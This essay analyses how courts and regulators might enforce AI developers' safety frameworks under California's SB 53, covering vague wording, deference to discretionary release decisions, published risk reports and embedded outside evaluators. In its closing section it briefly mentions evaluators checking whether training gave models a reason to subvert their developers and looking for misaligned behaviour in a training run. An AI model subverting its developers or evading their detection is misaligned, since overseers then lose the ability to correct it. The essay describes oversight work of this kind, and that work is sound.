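Developers don't yet have this reason to keep unclear wording, because no court has settled what any of their phrases mean. That could change after the first few rulings. If a court gave "safeguards against misalignment" a definite meaning, other developers might copy the phrase because its meaning was settled, and ordinary readers would need to know the case to understand the promise. Frameworks would then be less informative, but the public would not necessarily be less safe, because if the court had chosen the broader duty, every developer that copied the phrase would have that duty too.

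### Can the state fine a developer over a disputed word?

Courts usually apply contra proferentem in private disputes. Under SB 53, the state would use it to impose a penalty, and the state must generally give fair notice of what it punishes. Courts also tend to resolve real doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, a principle known as lenity, and they sometimes extend it to civil penalties.

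A developer has less reason than most defendants to complain that it lacked notice, because it wrote the words and could have changed them. But it did not write the rule for interpreting them, so if a judge announced for the first time that every doubt counts against the developer, OpenAI could fairly say that it had no warning of that rule in February.

A 1995 federal case, *General Electric v. EPA*, suggests how a court could handle the problem. The Environmental Protection Agency had fined General Electric $25,000 over its processing of toxic chemicals. The court accepted the agency's reading of its own regulation but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have been certain enough of that reading in advance. A court could likewise apply the broader reading of OpenAI's framework to future conduct without penalizing OpenAI for past conduct. To make OpenAI comply, California could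 seek a court order under its Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful practices.

SB 53 separately bans misleading statements. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance". If a court later adopted the broader reading, that statement would be wrong, but the act's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might still protect OpenAI. An unclear clause can therefore help a developer defend what it said about its compliance, even if it does not excuse the breach.

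### Clarify the clause or delete it?

A developer can also respond to contra proferentem by deleting the unclear clause. In the earlier example, suppose deleting it would draw criticism worth 5.5 but leave the developer with no duty to provide the safeguards.

| Developer's choice | Courts favor neither reading | Courts read the clause against the developer | Same, plus an expected fine of 1 for omitting the topic |
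|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the clause unclear | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| State the narrower duty | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Delete the clause | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

If courts favor neither reading of an unclear clause, the developer leaves it unclear. If courts read the clause against the developer (contra proferentem) but the law doesn't penalize leaving it out, the developer deletes it, and the public loses even the duty that the narrower reading would have imposed. The developer states what it means only when courts read unclear clauses against it and the law also penalizes omitting them.

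SB 53 partly protects against deletion. A framework has to describe how the developer approaches the risks of using its models internally, so a company could not drop that subject. It could still replace a detailed clause with a general sentence about monitoring, or move the clause to a separate voluntary policy. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" would make both responses harder if the state's regulator enforced it strictly. Reading unclear wording against the developer therefore works better in a state that also controls the content of frameworks.

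### What would settle the question

A court ruling on the GPT-5.3-Codex clause would show whether contra proferentem applies to safety frameworks. That would help interpret every developer's framework, even though their wording differs. But only the Attorney General can bring a penalty case under SB 53, and a settlement would leave the legal question open.

Lawmakers could settle this question sooner by writing the principle into the statute. New York's new office might be able to do the same through regulations, which would give developers notice before anyone faced a fine. A hypothetical provision might read: "If a framework has two reasonable readings, the developer must follow the more protective one until 30 days after it publishes a clarification."

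Under such a provision, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.3-Codex on schedule if it had adopted its narrower reading before February. But it explained the clause only on the day of the release, so it would have had to meet the broader duty for another 30 days. The provision would not define "appropriate", so lawmakers would need a separate default for that word, such as one based on peers' practice.

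## How closely should courts and regulators review a discretionary safety decision?

Reading unclear wording against its author does not help when the clause plainly lets the author decide. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to pause "if we determine that the model gives novices significant uplift", and then determines that the model does not. A court must then decide how far to trust that determination. SB 53 does not specify this, so a judge could do anything from accepting the developer's word to deciding the question afresh.

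### From full deference to a fresh decision

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice matters. A developer with this clause tests a new model on novices, and those who use it score 14 points higher than those who use only a search engine. The trial is small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 25 points. Two of the company's five biosecurity specialists ask for a larger trial, which would take six weeks. The company decides that the uplift is not significant and releases the model. A year later, a larger trial finds a gap of 23 points, and the Attorney General sues.

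| Level of review | What the court asks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Full deference | Did the company honestly decide that the uplift was not significant? | The developer wins |
| Review of process | Did it gather and weigh the evidence it could reasonably get? | Depends on how it handled the request for a larger trial |
| Review of reasonableness | Could a sensible developer have reached this conclusion on that evidence? | Either side could win |
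| Fresh decision | Was the uplift significant? | The developer probably loses |

Courts often combine these levels. When a trial judge has discretion, an appeals court usually asks only whether the judge abused it. According to Tennessee State Courts' *Exercising Discretion Worksheet* (2022), the appeals court may not substitute its own preference for the judge's, but it will find an abuse if the judge applied the wrong legal standard, clearly misread the facts or reached an illogical or unreasonable result. Under this approach, the developer would lose if it had treated 14 points as the largest plausible gap, but not merely because the court would have waited six weeks.

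### The business judgment rule

Company directors receive some of the strongest deference in American law. Under Delaware's business judgment rule, courts presume that directors making a business decision "acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief" that they were serving the company. According to the State of Delaware, the rule applies if the directors act with due care and most of them have no conflict of interest, even if the decision proves unwise.

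The standard statement of the presumption comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *Aronson v. Lewis* (1983). A parking company's directors had given a job at $150,000 a year and interest-free loans totalling $225,000 to a 75-year-old who owned 47% of its shares. Another shareholder complained that the man did little or no work and had chosen every director. The court held that the shareholder needed specific facts that cast reasonable doubt on the directors' right to the rule's protection, and that he had not supplied them. Courts have since replaced the case's test for when shareholders may sue on a company's behalf, but they still quote its statement of the presumption.

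Directors can lose this protection without being dishonest. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company, grossly negligent in approving its sale and held them liable. The chief executive had arranged to sell the company for $55 a share when the market price was about $38. The board approved the sale at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on his 20-minute talk. The directors had no documents, and none had read the merger agreement. The finance chief told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range, but nobody asked why or asked to see his study. The directors also did not learn that almost all the senior managers opposed the deal.

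The court did not insist on an outside valuation, because insiders often know a business better. It also judged the decision only on the information reasonably available that day, so the directors could not defend it with what they learned over the next four months. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a careless release by pointing out that nothing had gone wrong.

Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* describes the case as the only one in which Delaware courts made directors without a conflict of interest pay damages for breaching their duty of care. Afterward, insurance for directors became much more expensive, and the legislature let companies shield their directors from such damages. According to Morris James' *Court of Chancery Defines Unreasonable*, a later Delaware decision treated conduct as grossly negligent only if nobody could reasonably have made the same choice.

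Directors are more exposed when they rely on someone with a personal stake in the outcome. Potter Anderson's *McPadden v. Sidhu* describes a 2008 case in which a board let a vice-president run the sale of a business that he wanted to buy himself. He did not seek bids from the business's competitors, and the board relied on an outside opinion about the price that used figures prepared under his direction. The court found that these allegations, if true, amounted to gross negligence, and the outside opinion did not help the directors because the vice-president had controlled the information behind it.

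### The duty to watch for danger

Delaware directors also have a duty of oversight, which a court set out in the 1996 *Caremark* case. They must try to set up a system that alerts them to serious problems, and they must not ignore its warnings. According to Goodwin's *The Caremark Chimera* (2019), shareholders who sue must prove bad faith, for example by showing that directors knew they were not doing their jobs. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

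A shareholder of the ice cream maker Blue Bell nevertheless persuaded the Delaware Supreme Court to revive his claim against the company's directors in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* reports that he used company records to argue that the board had no system for monitoring food safety, an issue the court called "mission critical". Blue Bell's managers had complied with some food safety regulations, but that did not show that the directors were monitoring food safety. The court did not decide whether the directors were liable.

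Catastrophic risk is probably as central to a frontier AI developer as food safety is to an ice cream company. SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to claim that nobody warned them. A large developer must give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and violations. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

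An adherence duty can therefore affect directors even when the fine is small. Delaware courts do not protect directors who knowingly have their company break the law, even if doing so is profitable. If directors skipped a pause that their framework clearly required because a $1 million penalty was cheaper, shareholders might sue them.

### Why courts defer

Hindsight bias is one reason for courts and regulators to defer to developers. Suppose a careful developer releases ten models, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a serious incident. The chance of at least one incident is about 18%, even if every release was sensible. A judge will see only the release that went wrong, and people tend to think an event was more predictable once they know it happened.

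Judges also usually know less about a business than its directors do. They may be no better at interpreting a biosecurity trial than at valuing a railcar company.

Strict liability for bad outcomes could also make directors too cautious. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they want each company to take risks that pay off on average. A director who might have to pay for a failure would rather avoid those risks. Insurance prices rose after *Van Gorkom*, which shows that insurers worried about directors' liability, but not that boards turned down good deals. For an AI developer, too much caution could delay a model that helps defenders find software flaws before attackers do.

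These reasons apply less to a regulator with its own technical staff. It can understand the tests better than a judge can, and if it reviews a model before release, hindsight can't distort its view. The EU's AI Office, which sees a risk report before release, therefore has less reason to defer to the developer than a California judge who hears a case after an accident.

### What record would earn deference?

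Under a version of the business judgment rule, the result in the biology example would depend on the company's records.

| Part of the record | Would help earn deference | Could forfeit it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Staff report the 14-point gap and the range from 3 to 25 | Staff report only the 14 points |
| Dissent | The two specialists put their objection to the board and receive a reasoned answer | A manager leaves the objection out of the summary |
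| Outside advice | An independent laboratory chooses its own tests and sees all the results | The product team chooses what the laboratory sees |
| Board | Directors read the papers beforehand and have time to delay the release | Directors approve the release in a short call the evening before launch |

The developer would probably win with the better record, even though the later trial found a gap of 23 points. Its directors might, for example, have released the model to a few customers first and explained why this made a six-week delay unnecessary. With the worse record, the developer would lose its presumption, and the court would examine the decision itself. A mixed record is harder to judge. If the tests were excellent but the directors never heard about the dissent, *Van Gorkom* suggests that their decision was poorly informed, because they could have learned of the dissent by asking.

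Even a judge who found every fault in the table could not enforce a pause if the clause said only "may consider pausing".

### What SB 53 excuses

SB 53 itself includes one form of deference. Its ban on materially false or misleading statements does not cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exemption among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns.

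The developer has to satisfy both conditions. The exemption should not protect a chief executive who sincerely announces that a model is below a threshold without looking at the test results, or one who has read them and makes the announcement without believing it. This makes the exemption stricter than the business judgment rule, which forgives ordinary carelessness.

But the exemption does not cover breaches of the framework itself, so a developer that honestly misreads its data and releases a model above its own 20-point limit has broken the law. If the developer acted in good faith, the Attorney General may still decide not to sue, or the penalty may be smaller, since it depends on the severity of the violation.

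A developer can write its own exception for honest mistakes into its framework. If the framework says "we will pause if we determine in good faith that uplift is significant", an honest mistake about the uplift may not be a breach. The act is strict about honest mistakes when a promise is precise but may be lenient when it is discretionary, which gives developers a reason to prefer discretion.

How much a developer gains from discretionary wording depends on how closely courts review its decisions. With the earlier figures of a 30% chance of departing from the promise, a 50% chance of detection and a $1 million fine, a precise promise costs the developer $150,000 in expected penalties. A promise qualified by "if we determine" costs nothing if courts fully defer to the developer's decision. It costs $75,000 if they review the decision for reasonableness and find against the developer half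 the time. If they decide the question afresh and find against the developer nine times in ten, it costs $135,000, so the discretionary wording saves only $15,000.

A legislature could reverse the incentive to write vaguely by offering a good-faith defence only for breaches of precise promises. A developer whose framework left a decision to its own discretion would still have to show that the decision was reasonable.

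### Why the rule fits AI risks poorly

The business judgment rule governs disputes between shareholders and the people who manage their money. Shareholders choose to invest, elect the directors and share the profits when a risk pays off. Most people a dangerous model might harm do none of these things.

Suppose a release has a 95% chance of earning a company $200 million and a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, of which the company could pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt. Its shareholders gain $140 million on average. Shareholders and the people harmed together lose $310 million on average. The business judgment rule would protect directors who approved the release in the honest belief that it was best for the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the public interest, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how they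 do it.

The rule's condition that decision-makers have no conflict of interest also counts against extending it. A company's profit does not normally create a conflict for its directors, because shareholders want the profit too. But if review is meant to protect the public, the money a developer makes from releasing a model does create a conflict. Almost every release decision involves that money, so a court that applied the condition would rarely defer.

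Under Delaware law, courts can still defer to a company's decision despite some conflicts of interest. When a controlling shareholder buys out the others, courts apply the business judgment rule if the deal was conditioned from the start on approval by independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders, and both groups freely approve it. A regulator or an independent reviewer with power to delay a model release could fill a similar role, since the public cannot vote on the release.

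Expertise is also a weaker reason to defer to a developer when its mistakes mostly favor release. In 100 close decisions, half of them about dangerous models, a developer might correctly release all 50 safe models but also release 25 of the dangerous ones. A less expert regulator, deciding before release, might block 15 safe models and allow 15 dangerous ones. The developer is right 75 times and the regulator 70. But if releasing a dangerous model does 100 units of harm and blocking a safe one does 40, the developer's mistakes do 2,500 units of harm and the regulator's do 2,100.

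Reviewing only the process has a different weakness. A developer can hold the meeting, record the objection, commission the outside report and still release the model on the original date. A court could look for signs that the process could stop a release. For example, if each of 20 models had a 15% chance of needing a delay, the chance that none needed one would be only about 4%. A developer whose board had approved all 20 on schedule should be able to explain why. The reasons it publishes for each decision could provide some of the evidence that its process could stop a release.

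### How negligence law and agency review differ

Negligence law has long dealt with harm to outsiders, and it does not presume that a company's own judgment was sound. Judges and juries ask whether the company took reasonable care, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that following industry custom is not a complete defence. A developer could not excuse skipping a larger safety trial just by proving that its rivals skipped theirs.

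Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose the six-week delay costs the developer $6 million and would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point. The delay is worth $10 million, so skipping it is careless. If it would reduce the chance by only 0.3 points, it is worth $3 million, and skipping it is reasonable. When tests are immature, nobody may know which figure is closer, so this kind of review can be least reliable where developers have the most discretion.

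Victims could still sue for negligence even if courts reviewed compliance with the framework very deferentially. In SB 53's findings, the legislature also says that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That finding doesn't create an enforceable duty, but a plaintiff's lawyer would probably quote it.

Courts review government agencies differently. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court reviewed an agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The agency argued that carmakers would mostly install belts that drivers could detach, so the requirement might save few lives. The court rejected the decision partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. It left the policy choice to the agency but required it to examine the relevant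 data and give a rational explanation for its choice.

Under this approach, the developer in the biology example would have to explain why it rejected the larger trial and say whether it considered a limited release in the meantime. The court would not have to decide how long testing should last. The developer could not meet this requirement with meeting records alone, because its reasons would have to connect the evidence to the decision.

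LSU Law's *Judicial Review* explains that courts reviewing an agency's decision defer on questions of fact but decide questions of law for themselves. A judge could treat a framework similarly, deciding independently what "significant uplift" means, accepting well-supported test results, and asking for a reasoned explanation of how the results relate to that meaning. This is probably a better model than the business judgment rule, because it leaves the developer some room for technical judgment without letting it define its own duty. But courts presume that agency officials are honest and impartial, and a developer with money at stake has a weaker claim to that presumption. Its test results deserve more deference if an independent party has checked them.

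### Proposals for AI developers

In 2025, OpenAI asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a federal safety agreement. Such broad deference would have left state courts little to review. SB 53 adopted a much narrower version for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that declares it will follow those standards meets its state reporting duties by following them. The act has no equivalent for compliance with a framework.

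Other proposals would have added more expert review. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to help issue safety guidance and set auditing standards. An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". The bill also once provided for auditors to assess whether developers had "substantially complied" with their own protocols. Auditors could then have overlooked trivial departures and reported serious ones to the Attorney General. Lawmakers later dropped the audits, so a California judge may have to review a safety decision with no earlier independent assessment to rely on.

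The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standards for judging whether those commitments are good enough. It adds that the act does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. Closer review by courts would partly answer the complaint about verification but not the other two, because even a court that examined every detail of a release could enforce only what the developer's framework, or some other law, required.

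## Can reports on how discretion was used replace precise promises?

A developer could keep the words "if we determine" in its safety framework but have to publish each decision, with the evidence and reasons behind it, early enough for others to object. Anthropic built the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy largely on this idea. The company asks for a strong argument that a model is safe instead of naming tests and safeguards in advance. It concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

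### What developers report, and to whom

Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4 of its policy, the report describes each way its models could contribute to a catastrophe, the test results, the safeguards and the risk that remains. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The report covers every model that was publicly available on a cutoff date no more than 30 days before publication, and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis.

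The report must also discuss whether decisions made since the previous report to use new models internally still seem reasonable. Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a report, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. An open-ended safeguard in the policy can therefore become more definite in the report.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic may redact the public version for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. When the policy requires an external review, Anthropic chooses the reviewer in consultation with its board and with the trust's approval. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for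 public comments within 30 days, so the comments may arrive 37 days after the board has the report. Anthropic hopes to complete these external reviews before the board's review, but has not promised to.

In February 2026, Anthropic said none of its models yet required an external review, though it was already running trial reviews. By October, METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

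California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. For internal use, large developers send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public does not see these summaries. Developers may also redact the documents they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

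Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has to give a fuller explanation in its model report: it must justify its view that the risks are acceptable, describe how it reached the decision, and identify foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A developer might write that its argument fails if novices gain more than 20 points on a biology test. That would come close to a precise threshold, even if the developer's framework contained only the word "significant". But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

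OpenAI is moving towards safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough. In September 2026 it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to a summary by ITHome, a Chinese technology site, OpenAI said on 18 November that safety cases require stronger evidence of a model's behaviour throughout training and slow down releases. A safety case written before a run continues can change a decision that a later report could only describe, but it helps outsiders only if OpenAI shows it to them.

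### How far a reader can follow one decision

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for doing all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It explained much of its reasoning in the system card published with the model. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools built around it. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

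A reader can identify the decision, the main evidence for it and a weakness in that evidence. Sixteen people are a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and 17% of its researchers disagreed with their answer, the survey would still find no dissenter about one time in 20. To judge whether the decision was right, a reader would also need to know how Anthropic chose the 16, whether they owned shares in the company, and how many of them would have had to answer "yes" to change the result.

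Anthropic replaced the policy 19 days after it released Opus 4.6, and the new threshold was no longer about entry-level researchers, so readers could not ask the same questions about the next model and compare the answers.

### How published reasons give a vague word content

Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model gives novices "significant uplift". It reports that it judged an 8-point gap from one model not significant and a 24-point gap from another significant. If a third model produces a 30-point gap, the developer has to treat it as significant or explain what makes it different. Only gaps between 8 and 24 points remain undecided. If the developer then treats a 16-point gap as significant, the undecided range shrinks to between 8 and 16.

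After several decisions, "significant" would work almost like a number, although nobody had to choose that number before the tests existed. The Delaware courts gave "material" much of its meaning in the same way. But unlike a judge, a developer would be deciding its own case. It could release models with gaps of 8, 11, 14 and 17 points, and explain each time that the new model was only slightly more dangerous than the last. The gap would have more than doubled, even though no single decision looked like a change of policy. Comparing each model with the first as well as the most recent would reveal this drift.

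The wording also has to stay the same long enough for a developer to make several decisions under it. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in February, April and July 2026, and a decision made under one version is weaker evidence of what the company would decide under the next.

Readers also need results they can compare. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research warned that test results may reveal little about a model outside the settings of the test. If two developers test novices with different tools and for different lengths of time, a 16-point gap may mean something quite different at each company.

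Finally, someone has to be able to act on a bad explanation. The EU's AI Office can demand more information and restrict a model. California's Attorney General can do less, because a developer that openly gives a weak reason for using its discretion may not have broken any promise. The developer could change this by promising in its framework that "we will follow the reasoning in our earlier decisions unless we publish an explanation of why a new case is different." SB 53 would then require the developer to keep that promise.

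### Britain's record with "comply or explain"

Companies listed in Britain have worked under a similar system since the Cadbury Committee reported on corporate governance in 1992. They either follow a national code, for example by having different people serve as chair and chief executive, or explain publicly why they do not. Shareholders decide whether the explanation is good enough.

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. More of them followed Britain's corporate governance code over time, but those that departed from it often gave shareholders standard explanations that contained little information. A 2009 study of listed companies in many EU countries, carried out for the European Commission, judged the explanations inadequate in more than 60% of departures. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council,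 which maintains the British code, was still publishing advice on how to write a proper explanation. It wanted companies to give the background, a convincing reason, the risks and how they would reduce them, and a date for returning to the code if the departure was temporary.

Shareholders may have tolerated poor explanations because they cared more about profits. MacNeil and Li (2006) looked at large British companies that repeatedly departed from the code, and found that investors seemed more willing to excuse them when the companies' shares performed well. Customers and investors may be just as forgiving of an AI developer whose latest model is selling well.

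The British record also offers some support for flexibility. In a separate paper, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that simply complied. A strict rule would have pushed these companies into arrangements that suited them less. But distinguishing them from companies that were making excuses required detailed explanations.

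A developer with a vague framework has an easier task than a British company because it wrote its own code. If it promised only "appropriate" safeguards, it may never have to admit a departure, and so never have to explain one. "Comply or explain" would work better with a code that developers do not write themselves. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are a partial substitute. Anthropic has to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed the thresholds in those recommendations and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching standards. It can still rewrite the recommendations, but until it does, readers can compare its conduct with something more definite than "appropriate".

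### Late reports and missing facts

Suppose a mistaken release would do 100 units of harm, and outsiders who read the developer's report have a 40% chance of spotting the mistake. If they spot it, the developer withdraws the model or fixes the problem at once. How much harm the report prevents depends on when it appears and how quickly the harm happens.

| When the report appears | Harm prevented if it builds evenly over ten weeks | Harm prevented if it all happens on release |
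|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before release | 40 | 40 |
| Five weeks after release | 20 | 0 |
| Six months after release | 0 | 0 |

A report that comes after the developer has acted can still improve the next decision, so it is useful for risks that grow gradually or that the developer can correct. But it can't undo harms such as the theft of model weights. For irreversible harms like this, a report can replace a precise promise only if outsiders see it before the developer acts and someone can make the developer wait.

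Reports may also omit the facts that matter most. Details of a training run can reveal how capable the next model will be, but companies have reason to withhold them because they are valuable to rivals. Anthropic's policy makes external review mandatory for models that reach the threshold for automated AI research. For a model below that threshold, the company could publish a report with the crucial evidence on biological weapons blacked out, and no outsider would have to review it unless the trust asked.

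The ban on false statements may lead a cautious lawyer to keep a test score in a report but cut the explanation of why the score is not worrying. Readers would then lack the reasons they need to interpret the next decision.

### Are embedded evaluators in place?

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit them. These evaluators could see evidence that the companies will not publish, and examine decisions while there is still time to change them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an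 outsider cannot judge by testing the models alone.

The programmes have started, but on a limited scale. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

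*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the OpenAI agreements. A team of six from Apollo has four months to check specific claims, such as whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them.

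This is less access than an employee has. Apollo's team can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but concluded that it does not meet Sam Altman's September pledge.

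The companies have also sought control over what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies were still asking for strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

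Apollo's terms show how an agreement can protect secrets without leaving readers uninformed. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, even when it can't publish the information itself.

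The evaluators' independence varies. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to and free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. Anthropic's policy bars anyone with a "financial interest" in the company from reviewing its Risk Reports, but does not specify whether a partnership like this counts.

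Access also has little effect if the developer can ignore the evaluators' findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. A developer could give the findings more weight by promising in its framework not to release a model until it has published a reply to the evaluators' objections. The framework could also specify which systems evaluators can examine and how soon they may publish.
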